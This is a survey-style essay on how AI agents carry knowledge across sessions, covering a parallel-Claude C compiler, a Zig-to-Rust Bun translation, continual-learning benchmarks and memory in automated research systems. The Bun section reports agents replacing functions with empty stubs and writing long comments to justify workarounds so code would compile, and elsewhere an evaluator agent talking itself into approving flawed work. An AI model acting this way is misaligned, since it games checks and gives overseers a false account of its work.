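An experimenter could test this by asking the first agent and two successors to predict the results of the next ten restarts. One successor would get only the first agent's notes, and the other would get the raw logs as well. If the second successor's predictions were closer to the first agent's, it would have learned something from the logs that the notes had missed.

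This reply to Lee works only if someone keeps the records, including the model's reasoning, and the model stays the same. Andreessen counts it as an advantage that an agent's model can be replaced while its files are kept. Replacing the model preserves whatever the notes state, but different weights may produce a different, possibly better, hunch from the same logs.

Length is a more serious limit. One project described below produced 140 million tokens in two weeks, enough to fill a 1-million-token context window 140 times. A successor can read only the parts of such a record that it chooses, and a hunch may rest on a faint pattern across hundreds of sessions, so no single part would be enough to reproduce it.

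The order in which a successor learns about events can matter too. For example, an agent might be confident that a restart will succeed, and if the restart fails, it might doubt everything else it concluded that morning. A successor that reads the complete transcript sees the confident prediction before the failure, as its predecessor did. But if it starts from a summary with the outcome at the top, it may treat the failure as one more fact and never develop the doubt. Some hunches also grow over many sessions, with each session changing what the agent looks at next. A successor might have to reread nearly everything to recover one of these hunches.

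So rereading is a good answer to Lee for yesterday's session, but a much weaker one for the months of experience he mainly has in mind.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

The research organisation Ought tried an extreme version of this way of working with human programmers. From September to November 2018, the programmers worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. Each had ten minutes and then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. Ought wanted to find out whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them into parts that require no knowledge of the whole.

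The 103 volunteers worked on 40 problems for 48 hours in total and solved four. They spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90. This is weak evidence against handovers, because Ought ran no rigorous comparison with people working alone, the players had little practice at working in relay, and some problems got only a few turns.

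One participant remembers opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The most productive turns came when an earlier participant had left a self-contained task. On a problem about primes, for instance, someone had noted that the solution needed a fast primality test, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

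The longest chain had 41 players and took almost seven hours. A one-line error stayed in the code until the end and is probably why they failed. Project Euler could automatically check a final answer, but the players had no automatic check on the intermediate steps.

An AI agent could have read the ten pages in seconds. It would also have been more likely to find the error in the time available, provided it thought to recheck the code it had inherited.

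### A compiler built over 2,000 sessions

AI agents have since completed far larger projects in short sessions. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C in early 2026. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could compile a working version of the Linux operating system.

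Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told the agents to keep detailed progress files, and an agent stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches. To avoid duplicating work, an agent claimed a task by writing a small text file. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose a different one.

Carlini put most of his own effort into tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. High-quality test suites for C compilers already existed, so a new instance could run one, see what failed and pick a failure to fix. This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because compiling it is one giant task. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

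Carlini helped the agents make progress again by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a trusted reference. A new test compiled most of the kernel with GCC and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed to work, the fault was in those files, and further rounds could narrow it down. This meant different agents could find different bugs.

The tests didn't give new instances everything they needed. The agents often rewrote functions that already existed, and Carlini assigned one of them to merge the duplicates. Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones. He introduced stricter automatic checks, but still couldn't remove several of the compiler's limitations.

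This resembles Naur's second group of compiler programmers, who added to a design they had not fully understood. Carlini's own explanation is that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities, and evidence from one project isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations. Chris Lattner, the creator of several widely used compilers and programming languages, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Willison (2026) highlights the review's point that design and stewardship become more important when AI automates implementation.

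### Translating Bun from one language to another

The agents in a later project had an even better answer key. Jarred Sumner wrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in the language Zig. It had memory errors that another language, Rust, can often catch before a program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days, with up to 64 instances working at a time and about $165,000 of model use. He estimates that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year.

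Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an Anthropic model before its release, so he isn't a neutral judge. But the translated program is in real use. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code.

Before any instance translated a file, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in the Zig code should be written in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide called PORTING.md. Other instances worked out how long each piece of data had to remain in memory and recorded their answers in a table for later instances to consult. The old code specified what each new file had to do. Bun's test suite, which had over a million individual checks, was written in TypeScript, so it could test both the Zig and Rust versions.

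When the instances made mistakes, Sumner usually changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. About two minutes into the full translation, they began using Git commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work, so he had Claude add a rule against those commands. Later, when they were trying to get the code to compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Changing the instructions corrected the instances faster than a manager can change a whole team's habits, and it didn't require them to remember their mistakes.

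Sumner also used the instances' lack of context when reviewing changes. At least two instances reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not its author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. A fresh reviewer is not biased by having written the change. Anthropic likewise found that agents confidently praise their own mediocre output, and that it is easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical.

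The project still had one long-serving member. Sumner had written the first version of Bun by himself, and for most of the 11 days he watched the instances' output and changed the process when something looked wrong. The project is good evidence that short-lived instances can do a year's worth of programming under an experienced engineer, but much weaker evidence that they could have done this without him.

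### Stale notes and copied errors

The translation is known to have broken 19 things that worked before, all of which Sumner's team has fixed. One of these regressions came from a placeholder. In the Zig version, a block of memory had room for 2,048 file names. An instance wrote 64 in the Rust version, with a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value, but the placeholder stayed in. This cut Bun's total limit from 8.4 million file names to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The lower limit also exposed an old error that the instances had copied from the Zig code.

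That comment was accurate when the instance wrote it, but writing a task down didn't ensure anyone would do it. Anthropic's feature list handles this better, because an unfinished feature stays marked as failing until an agent changes the mark.

Stale notes can be harder to detect in research, where no test will fail when a note goes out of date. "Halving the learning rate did not help" may be true for one dataset but false once the group switches to another. A more useful note would include the dataset, the code version and the number of attempts, so that a later instance could judge whether the result still applied.

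Detailed plans can also spread errors. When Anthropic added an agent that turned a short request into a full specification, it told the agent to avoid detailed technical choices, because a mistake in one could affect everything built afterwards. Similarly, if the first agent on a research project writes that the data are clean, later instances may never check. It would help to record what the agent inspected separately from what it concluded.

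Carlini's method of claiming tasks prevents two agents from working on the same task at the same time. It doesn't stop an agent from repeating an experiment that already failed, unless someone has kept the result and the agent looks for it. Some automated research systems keep shared records to prevent this repetition.

### Research without an answer key

A good test suite replaces a lot of project context. An instance with no memory of the project can run the tests to learn what still needs fixing. The agents had existing test suites and GCC for the compiler, and the old program and its tests for Bun.

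Research projects often have nothing comparable. Anthropic's first agent could list more than 200 features because people already know what a chat website does, but nobody can list a research project's discoveries in advance. With the diverging run, a test can show whether training got past step 40,000, but deciding whether the latest change fixed the problem still takes judgment. An open research question also has no equivalent of GCC to check results against, because anything that could supply the right answer would already have settled the question.

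Some research tasks are closer to the Bun project. Reproducing a published result, moving training code to new hardware and making a program faster without changing its output all come with something to check the work against. Researchers can also create partial tests, for example by putting a known fault into a small training run and seeing whether an agent finds it.

When no test exists, people can sometimes write down part of their judgment. In another Anthropic experiment, an engineer gave agents written criteria for web page design, including originality, and gave the evaluating agent examples with detailed scores. The pages generally got better over five to fifteen rounds. In one case, the designing agent spent nine rounds refining a conventional site for a Dutch art museum, then discarded it and built a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could move through.

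The criteria could also steer the work by accident. A phrase about "museum quality" pushed the designs towards a similar look. When the engineer extended the method to whole applications, the evaluator at first found real problems, then justified approving the work anyway. Over several rounds, the engineer had to read its logs, find where its judgment differed from their own and revise its instructions. A designer can do that in an afternoon because a bad page is easy to spot, but the head of a research group may have to wait months to learn which of an agent's rejected ideas were good.

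## Tests of whether agents improve with experience

Short-lived instances finished both the C compiler and the Bun translation, but neither project shows how much the instances' notes helped. To find out, someone would have to rerun the same project without the notes.

Most benchmarks can't measure whether agents improve with experience either, because they reset the agent after every task, erasing what it learned. Suppose two agents each fix twenty bugs in one codebase. If both could keep their history, the first would learn where everything is and speed up, while the second would still search from scratch each time. If the benchmark reset them after every bug, they might get the same score.

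Keeping an agent's history between problems isn't enough to test whether it improves. An agent that solves 80 percent of problems throughout hasn't improved, but it will outscore one that climbs from 40 to 60 percent. A rising score may also mean only that the later problems were easier. The problems must also have something in common, so that solving some can help with others. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) gives the example of questions from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, which can be given in sequence even though solving one gives no particular help with the next.

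### A control run without memory

Continual Learning Bench, published in June 2026 by lead author Parth Asawa and colleagues at Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Snorkel AI, tests agents on six sequences of 12 to 120 related tasks. (It is a different test from Dou and colleagues' CL-bench.) Each sequence has a hidden structure that the agent has to discover as it goes, and conditions change partway through.

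In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon products and reviews with cryptic table names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and each one reduces its reward. An agent that remembers the tables can answer a later question after one query, while an agent starting fresh might need two or three. After question 20, electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays in place, so an agent that relies on its memory can get a plausible but wrong answer.

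To separate learning from starting ability, the researchers run each system twice on the same tasks, once with its history and once with a reset before every task. The gain is the difference in reward:

gain = *r*(with history) − *r*(without history)

An agent that starts near the top has little room to improve, so the researchers divide the gain by the room that was left:

normalized gain = (*r*(with history) − *r*(without history)) / (*r*(maximum) − *r*(without history))

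If an agent averages 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the normalized gain is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. An agent that goes from 0.80 to 0.85 also gets 0.25, although its raw gain is a third as large.

Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that earlier ones should help with later ones. Each system ran every sequence five times with its history, except Codex, which mostly had a single run.

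### Where the gains came from

The best system kept its whole history in the context window. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it had a normalized gain of 25.4 percent and cost $30 for one run through all six sequences. The most expensive system, ACE, keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after each task. With GPT-5.4, it gained 8.6 percent and cost about $63 per run.

The sequences vary widely around the average of 25.4 percent. The last column of this table is calculated from the totals that Snorkel AI and its partners published for Sonnet with plain context.

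| Sequence | Tasks | What an agent can discover | What changes | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | 12 | Growth rates and price effects | The store whose sales the agent sees | 71% |
| Database questions | 40 | Table names and data formats | The database, after question 20 | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Channels in use, including silent ones | More transmitters become active | 24% |
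| Bug fixes | 19 | Layout and test commands of the code | The codebase, after the ninth bug | 23% |
| Patient survival | 20 | Factors that predict survival | The study, every four tasks | 7% |
| Poker | 120 | An opponent's fixed habits | The opponent, four times | 3% |

Nearly half of the overall result comes from the sales forecasts. Without them, the average would be about 16 percent. For each forecast, the agent sees one store's figures for the past year, and older figures are unavailable unless the agent has saved them. Much of the gain may therefore come from having more data. That is useful, but it reflects good record-keeping more than the judgment Patel and Lee have in mind.

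The patient-survival sequence most closely resembles research. The agent has to combine five biased studies of an invented disease, each with its own variables and column names, and it gets no feedback on how good its estimates are. Experts judged that the underlying pattern was learnable, but none of the systems found it. Sonnet's gains on this sequence and on poker are too small to distinguish from zero.

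The bug fixes may understate how much an agent could learn from a private codebase, because they come from two public Python projects. The models may well have seen these projects in training, which would leave them less to learn.

Full marks on the database sequence would require answering all 40 questions correctly without any exploratory queries, which nobody could do on the first question. Sonnet's 25.4 percent therefore also doesn't mean that it learned a quarter of what it could have.

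### Plain context against memory tools

The researchers concluded that plain context beats systems built to manage memory. A copy of Snorkel AI's leaderboard from 25 November 2026 gives somewhat different figures from the paper. Comparing systems that all use GPT-5.4 removes differences between models:

| Memory method | Gain, paper | Gain, November | Reward, November | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
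| Plain context | 20.1% | 18.9% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Mem0 | 20.2% | 22.4% | 14.8% | $18 |
| Notepad | 7.8% | 15.6% | 10.4% | $14 |
| ACE playbook | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.6% | $63 |

Mem0 extracts short memories at each step and retrieves the ones that seem most relevant. In November it had a higher gain than plain context but a lower reward. The reward column compares every system with the same baseline, GPT-5.4 without its history. A system can learn more and still do worse if it starts from a lower level, as Mem0 sometimes did. On the bug fixes, GPT-5.4 without its history earned 9.45 points out of 19 in the plain-context setup but 8.13 in the Mem0 setup.

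Some of that difference may be luck, because the researchers ran the baseline without history only once for each system and sequence. An unlucky baseline run makes a system's gain look larger, and the published margins of error don't account for this. The notepad's gain also doubled between the paper and the November copy, which is another reason to be cautious about a gap of a few points. Mem0 and plain context have roughly equal gains, plain context is ahead on reward, and the playbook offers poor value.

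The overall result favouring plain context doesn't hold for the bug fixes, the only sequence that consists of repairing software. On that sequence, the playbook earned the highest reward of all twelve systems and Mem0 had the largest gain, while plain context with GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing.

Giving an agent a notepad can also hurt its performance. Over the 120 hands, Sonnet won 317 big blinds (a poker game's standard bet) when it forgot each hand before the next, but only 115 when it had a notepad. It won 340 when the earlier hands stayed in its context, so the problem must have been how it wrote or used the notes rather than remembering earlier hands.

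Other experiments suggest how learning from experience can fail. In a twelve-round code-repair test, *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) held the stored skills fixed and changed only how widely the agent could retrieve them. This determined whether a skill that worked on one family of bugs improved or reduced overall performance. Wang (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, found that repeated improvements to an agent added up only when the process also checked for regressions. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that external memory moves the conflict behind catastrophic forgetting into retrieval, where old and new records compete, rather than removing it.

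### Early beliefs that outlast the evidence

Snorkel AI and its partners say that a common failure across leading systems is that an agent forms a wrong belief early and keeps it even after feedback shows that its answers are wrong.

Their most detailed example of a failure to revise comes from the patient-survival sequence. By the fifteenth task, an agent with a notepad had worked through three other studies of the same disease. It had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, 28 of which depended on variables that the current study didn't measure. The earlier studies had measured many of them. But the agent decided that these were "cohort definitions from a different study schema that don't apply here", although Asawa confirms that they did apply. It gave all 28 groups the same estimate, the average for everyone in the current study, and received a reward of 0.005, when the best possible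 is about 0.16.

The agent had the evidence but failed to see that it was relevant, much as Glasgow's physicists could have read about the pork fat in the Russian book without realizing that it mattered. The agent received no feedback in this sequence, so it wasn't ignoring a correction.

An agent forecasting furniture sales made the opposite mistake. After a score of 0.945, it decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, and it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next score, 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated demand for the same bed frame, and it forecast sales rising from 321 to 580 over five years. Each score was a single number covering 75 forecasts, so the agent had no basis for either conclusion about the bed frame.

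Advice to trust its notes more might have helped the first agent but not the second, which needed to give less weight to the latest result and more to what it had seen over several years. Researchers also have to weigh earlier conclusions against new results whenever a run fails and they don't yet know why. An agent that decides on the first day that the learning rate is at fault might explain away later signs of bad data, or it might change its diagnosis after every restart.

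People also hold on to early beliefs. Snorkel AI was still working on human baselines in November, so it is unknown whether a person would have done better on these tasks, or by how much.

### Other ways to test learning

*SWE-Bench-CL* (2025) arranges real software issues from GitHub in the order they arose. It includes measures of how much earlier issues help with later ones and how much the agent forgets. The paper proposes comparing agents with memory switched on and off and predicts that memory will help, but it does not run the comparison. Asawa's team says the test's scoring, which records only whether the agent solved an issue, is too easy to separate leading systems. Their own bug-fix sequence also counts the steps the agent takes.

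*AgentCL*, by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, criticizes most existing tests for checking whether an agent can find and reason about things in a long conversation or document. It instead uses controlled sequences of tasks in coding, online research and language reasoning to test whether agents can combine what they learned in different tasks.

ImprintBench covers changes to a model's weights in a way that neither of the previous tests does. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces it as a test of how systems absorb news events, changes to open-source software and a user's shifting preferences. To do well, a system has to remember new facts, replace beliefs that have gone out of date, combine new facts with old ones, and use a fact when the question only hints at it. Methods that retrain the model and methods that look things up both failed in systematic ways,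 so updating the weights doesn't automatically fix stale beliefs. Continual Learning Bench doesn't yet provide evidence on this, because none of the twelve systems tested on it updates its weights.

The largest test is the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), for which more than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks with five levels each. An agent has to pass each level to reach the next. In one task, a chip design team uses an old version of a processor. The agent first lists the bug fixes the team is missing, and three of the four later levels use that list. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7 percent of levels, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2 percent.

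These low scores don't show that the agents fail to learn. The exam compares agents that get one submission per level with agents that get feedback and a second submission, but has no comparison between agents with and without a history, so the scores mix learning with ordinary ability. An agent that fails an early level also loses every later level of that task.

### Repeated machine learning problems

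*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test with a proper control and work that resembles AI research. Five agents were given sequences of three to five related problems, such as forecasting traffic or finding the equation behind noisy data. They had 30 minutes per problem to write code, run experiments and choose a final solution, which the researchers then scored on hidden data. One copy of each agent kept its session and files from problem to problem, while the control copy started fresh each time.

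Experience made all five agents faster. A quarter of the way through the half hour, the experienced agents led their fresh copies by 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly better solutions, by an average of 7.6 points. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.4 finished about level with their fresh copies, and the two strongest agents, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finished slightly behind theirs.

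Agents with a history gained nearly all of their advantage at the start. They reached a working solution sooner, and for most of them that first solution was also better. After that, they improved no faster than the fresh agents. They had learned how to get started, which is more like a newcomer learning their way around the code than a researcher developing better judgment.

Qin and colleagues also tried replacing the history with cards on which agents had recorded their findings, the evidence for them and when they might not hold. These are good notes by the standards of the handovers described earlier. On one sequence, three of the four agents tested found a better first solution with relevant cards than with cards from unrelated problems, but the relevant cards slowed their search afterwards. For Sonnet and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards improved the final result about as much as the relevant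 ones. Some of the benefit of notes may therefore come from general good practice rather than project-specific information.

Some agents did worse because of their experience. Very specific cards led Sonnet to stick with a weaker kind of model, and other agents applied an earlier lesson where it didn't fit. This is again the problem of agents holding on to early beliefs, in a setting closer to a research group's work.

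The strongest agents may have gained least because they already did well from a fresh start. This fits Greenblatt's view that better models can make up for poor learning on the job. But most of the comparisons use only one pair of runs each, so small differences between agents may not hold up if the runs are repeated.

### Claims about newer models

Continual Learning Bench has no results for the best current models. Its November leaderboard still listed only the twelve original systems, the newest of which uses Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026. Other leaderboards on the same page included GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2.

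Anthropic reported that access to memory files improved Claude Fable 5's performance in *Slay the Spire*, a deck-building card game, three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. According to the newsletter Natural20, Fable also reached the final act three times as often. This suggests that newer models make better use of their own notes. However, Fable's gain could still be small if Opus 4.8 barely benefited, and the result comes from a single game that Anthropic chose.

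### From short tasks to months of research

The task sequences in these tests are short. The longest in Continual Learning Bench is 120 poker hands, and GPT-5.4 with plain context completed the benchmark's 90 radio scans for less than $2. In Qin and colleagues' test, a full sequence takes at most two and a half hours. *MetaClaw* (2026) spreads its 934 questions over 44 workdays, but the workdays are simulated.

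The length of the test sequences matters most for the success of plain context. Keeping everything is an obvious advantage when it all fits in the window, or nearly fits, but six months of research wouldn't fit. Asawa calls his tasks medium-horizon and wants to add longer sequences. He doesn't present plain context as the long-term answer.

The tasks also differ from research in that research groups often have to work with subtle and noisy signs of improvement. Asawa's team asked its reviewers to look out for sequences in which these signs were too subtle or noisy to learn from in the time available. That is sensible when designing a test, since a low score on such a sequence would be meaningless, but it means that adding more tasks chosen this way wouldn't remove the difference.

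Failures on these tests are more informative than successes. An agent that can't apply evidence from an earlier study a few tasks later is unlikely to do so after four months and several hundred sessions. Success shows only that an agent can learn when earlier tasks contain a lesson that soon proves useful.

The speed result is harder to extend to longer projects. Fresh agents nearly caught up within half an hour because they could run many quick experiments and rediscover what the others remembered. When Qin and colleagues varied the time limit on one sequence, agents with a history had a smaller final advantage with an hour per problem than with 15 minutes. That supports the view that forgetting makes automated research take more time and compute, but not that it makes it impossible. How much more depends on the experiments that have to be repeated. Repeating a few minutes of work takes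 almost no resources, but a laboratory can't afford to have every new instance repeat a training run that takes a week and thousands of chips.

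## Experiment logs and program databases in automated research systems

A research group can avoid repeating a week-long training run if the next AI instance can find its result. Several systems that already run machine learning experiments keep records for this purpose. Some store little more than programs and scores, while others also keep failed attempts and the reasons for trying them.

### Searching from a store of programs

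In an evolutionary program search, nearly everything the system has learned sits in a program database. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced this approach with FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that looks for new mathematical constructions. FunSearch changes one function of up to 20 lines. Its successor AlphaEvolve, from 2025, can change a whole file of several hundred. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the following loop:

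1. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate and returns a score.
2. The software samples a parent program from the database, along with a few others as inspiration.
3. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions.
4. A language model proposes a change to the parent, usually as a passage to find and a passage to put in its place.
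5. The software applies the change, and the evaluator scores the new program.
6. The software stores the new program with its score and returns to step 2.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt shows an earlier version with 79.6 percent accuracy and the current one with 86.2 percent. The model suggests a different optimiser and six blocks of layers instead of three, and the evaluator then tests the result.

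Each request starts with a fresh context, so the model knows about earlier attempts only through the programs in the prompt. If the software always chose the best program to include, the search would soon stall on small variations of it, according to *RankEvolve* (2026), which applies the method to ranking search results.

One remedy is to divide the programs into islands, which are populations that evolve separately. Occasionally, the best programs from each island migrate to its neighbours. FunSearch also periodically wipes its weakest islands and restarts them with programs from stronger ones.

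The other remedy is a grid called MAP-Elites. RankEvolve's grid sorts programs by length and by how much their text differs from the rest of the population. Each measure is divided into ten bands, so an island has 100 cells. A new program takes a cell if the cell is empty or the program already there has a lower score. A short, unusual program with a mediocre score can survive because it competes only with the program in its cell. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's description mentions islands and MAP-Elites without giving details, so the clearest accounts come from OpenEvolve, an open-source version.

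AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on this problem in 56 years. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result on about three-quarters and beat it on about a fifth. It also sped up the training of the language models it runs on. No model instance needed context beyond a single prompt. These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that original discoveries need someone who carries half-formed thoughts from day to day, though Lee could fairly reply that people chose the problems.

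The database's contribution is less certain. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) disputes that such searches have a large advantage over simpler methods. The database also keeps a limited record. In OpenEvolve, once a better program takes a cell, the search can no longer start from the old one, and the reason for a change is kept only if the model wrote it in a comment.

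### Trees of drafts and running logs

AIDE, an agent for machine learning engineering, arranges its attempts as a tree in which each node is a complete script with its result. The agent writes several first drafts, then repeatedly picks a node to debug or improve and adds the new version as a branch of that node. AI Scientist-v2, which also writes papers about its experiments, uses a similar search. The tree records which earlier script each version came from, so the agent can go back to an earlier branch when the current one fails. But the agent can use a lesson from one branch on another only if the software puts it in the prompt.

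Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in early 2026, keeps a plain log instead. An agent tries to improve a small language model in five-minute training runs. A person writes the guidance, and the agent may edit only the training script. According to the codebase guide *Autoresearch*, the agent makes a change, saves it in Git, trains the model and reads the score. If the score improves, the agent logs the change as "keep". Otherwise it restores the previous code and logs the attempt as "discard". Each cycle takes five to seven minutes, so an agent can run about 70 to 95 experiments in eight hours.

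If the log of the diverging training run had included a "discard" line, the agent in the next session would have seen that halving the learning rate did not help. Users also post reports of whole sessions, including failed attempts, and other agents can read these reports before they start. But a typical entry gives the change and its score, and omits why the agent expected the change to work.

The log can also record lucky results as real improvements. Training scores vary slightly between identical runs. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect. By chance alone, the best of them will score about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. The agent keeps that change, then discards any real improvement too small to beat the lucky score. Later instances inherit a false "keep" and several false "discards". Repeating the best few runs would catch most of these errors, which is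 easy when each run takes five minutes but much less practical when each takes a week.

### Storing the reasons

Newer systems try to preserve more of the lessons from each attempt. The commercial version of AlphaEvolve saves "descriptive structural insights" with the scores, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. *CUCo* (2026) keeps every candidate it evaluates, including the ones it eliminates, and summarises patterns across generations for use in later prompts. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) stores descriptions of what changed between programs, because whole programs use so many tokens that only a few fit in the prompt.

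*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) separates findings from notes about code. The agents that direct the research receive the findings at the start of each round. The agent that writes the code starts with a fresh context each time and relies on a short overview of the codebase and a longer, searchable file. The division makes sense because choosing the next hypothesis rarely requires knowing which file contains the data loader.

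*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan et al., 2026) puts a persistent agent in charge of each island. The agent's conversation continues for the whole search and is compacted when necessary. The archive keeps every program the agent submits, including failures, with the agent's own description. Between submissions, the agent can run experiments of its own design, and the search found better programs with these experiments than without them. Both versions kept the conversation and archive, so the comparison measures the value of experiments but does not measure the value of memory.

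Glia and its successor, Engram, both from MIT, handle memory differently. Glia's agents form a hypothesis about a computer system, write code, test it and study the results. Each agent works in a single context window and shares nothing with other agents. Engram, described in *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh et al., 2026), uses a series of agents that each leave two records. The Archive holds the agent's code, logs and results, while the Research Digest explains what the agent tried, what it learned, what failed and what to try next. The next agent starts with an empty context, reads the Digest and looks up details in the Archive when it needs them.

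*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AiScientist, which applies the same principle to a team of agents. Separate agents read a paper, set priorities, write code and run experiments, under a coordinator that receives only short summaries. The details go into shared files, where agents can add to the experiment log but not overwrite it, and can revise a plan as long as the earlier versions remain available.

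| System | Code and scores | Failed attempts | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | Best program in each cell | Mostly dropped | Only in code comments |
| AIDE | Every script in the tree | Kept as nodes | Short plans |
| Autoresearch | Changes that helped | One line each | Rarely |
| AgenticEvolve | Every submission | Kept | Agent's descriptions and conversation |
| Glia | Lost to other agents | Lost to other agents | Lost to other agents |
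| Engram | Archive | Archive and Digest | Digest |
| AiScientist | Shared files | Permanent log | Diagnoses and successive plans |

### Taking the record away

Karimi and colleagues tested Engram on the problem of copying a large dataset from one cloud region to many others as cheaply as possible within a time limit. The best published human solution costs $626. *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research*, a post about the project, reports average costs over ten runs of $662 for Engram, $706 for Glia and $728 for OpenEvolve.

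One Engram run shows how recording the reason for an approach can help later agents. The run started with a solution that cost $772 and relied on shortcuts for finding cheap routes. A second agent restated the task as a mixed-integer linear program, a formal set of costs and constraints for a solver, and the cost rose to $1,104. A follow-up attempt brought no improvement. The next agent read in the Digest why its predecessors had tried this approach, simplified the formulation and cut the cost to $644.

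Autoresearch's rule would have reverted the change at $1,104. A program database might have kept the program if it was the first in its cell, but would have shown a later model only complicated code with a terrible score. The agents' prompt had partly suggested the approach by telling them to treat the problem as an optimisation and then approximate it. But when Karimi and colleagues gave a much vaguer prompt to agents running OpenAI's o3, Engram found the same kind of solution in one run, at a cost of $623.

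Karimi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed on this task:

| What carries forward | Average cost |
|---|---|
| One agent's own context | $902 |
| One agent's context, with older parts summarised | $765 |
| The best code, passed to a fresh agent | $700 |
| Code, logs and written findings | $662 |

Most of the $240 improvement came from starting afresh with the best code so far. The logs and findings account for the last $38, which cut the remaining gap to the human solution from $74 to $36. Passing on code alone did hardly better than Glia, which took the best of four agents that shared nothing. Removing either the Digest or the Archive from Engram made the results slightly worse, and removing the Digest hurt more. An agent with only one of them can probably recover some of what the other contained.

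The benefit depends on the problem. In reordering database tables so that a language model could reuse more of its key-value cache, Engram scored 0.721, Glia 0.719 and OpenEvolve 0.714. On six further problems, Engram beat OpenEvolve on four, once by only 0.001. Reasons seem to matter most when a good solution requires switching to a different kind of program and accepting worse scores along the way.

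AiScientist completed 74 cycles of experiments in 23 hours without human help on a machine learning task, detecting insults in online comments. It improved its best result 18 times, and its score for distinguishing insults from other comments rose from 0.903 to 0.982, where 1 is perfect.

Chen and colleagues then removed the shared files and repeated two sets of tests. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce published machine learning papers from scratch, the average score fell from 33.7 to 27.3. On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 past machine learning competitions, the number in which AiScientist would have won a medal fell from 18 (82 percent) to 11 (50 percent), though it still produced valid entries about as often. The files therefore helped much more with improving a first version than with getting it to work.

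Qin and colleagues found almost the reverse, that experience gave agents a faster start but little advantage by the end. But their agents carried experience between separate half-hour problems, whereas AiScientist's agents worked on one problem for up to 24 hours, and the lost records described that same problem. AiScientist's result is closer to a research group's situation, and it strengthens the case for keeping project context.

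However, the 32-point drop probably overstates the value of memory alone. Chen and colleagues designed the system around the files, which also carry information between specialists during a run, so removing them damages coordination too. They found that without the files, successful PaperBench runs needed more coding and experiments than unsuccessful ones. With the files, successful runs involved more checking. This fits the idea that agents without records repeat work.

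### Where agents fail on whole research tasks

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) is closer to open research than reproducing a paper or entering a competition, where somebody else has chosen the target. It takes five prizewinning or highlighted conference papers from 2025, keeps the data, scoring code and existing methods, and removes the method each paper proposed. An agent has to invent a method, run the experiments and beat the best existing method left in the code.

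An agent running GPT-5 attempted each of the five projects three times, with 12 hours and a $10 model budget per attempt. It completed 26.5 percent of the projects' smaller tasks and beat the existing methods in one of the 15 attempts. That attempt also beat the original paper's withheld solution. Garikaparthi and colleagues note that in this attempt, unlike the others, the agent tracked its results, made targeted changes and recovered from errors without repeating itself. They also tried AI Scientist-v2, which performed poorly.

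Progress usually levelled off after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best attempt at each task another 12 hours and $10, but the agents spent much of the extra time on retries. Some of the failures they list are failures of memory. Agents running several experiments at once lost track of what they had tried, what had failed and what remained open. Summaries dropped important information, and irrelevant tool output filled the context window. AiScientist's permanent log directly addresses problems like these.

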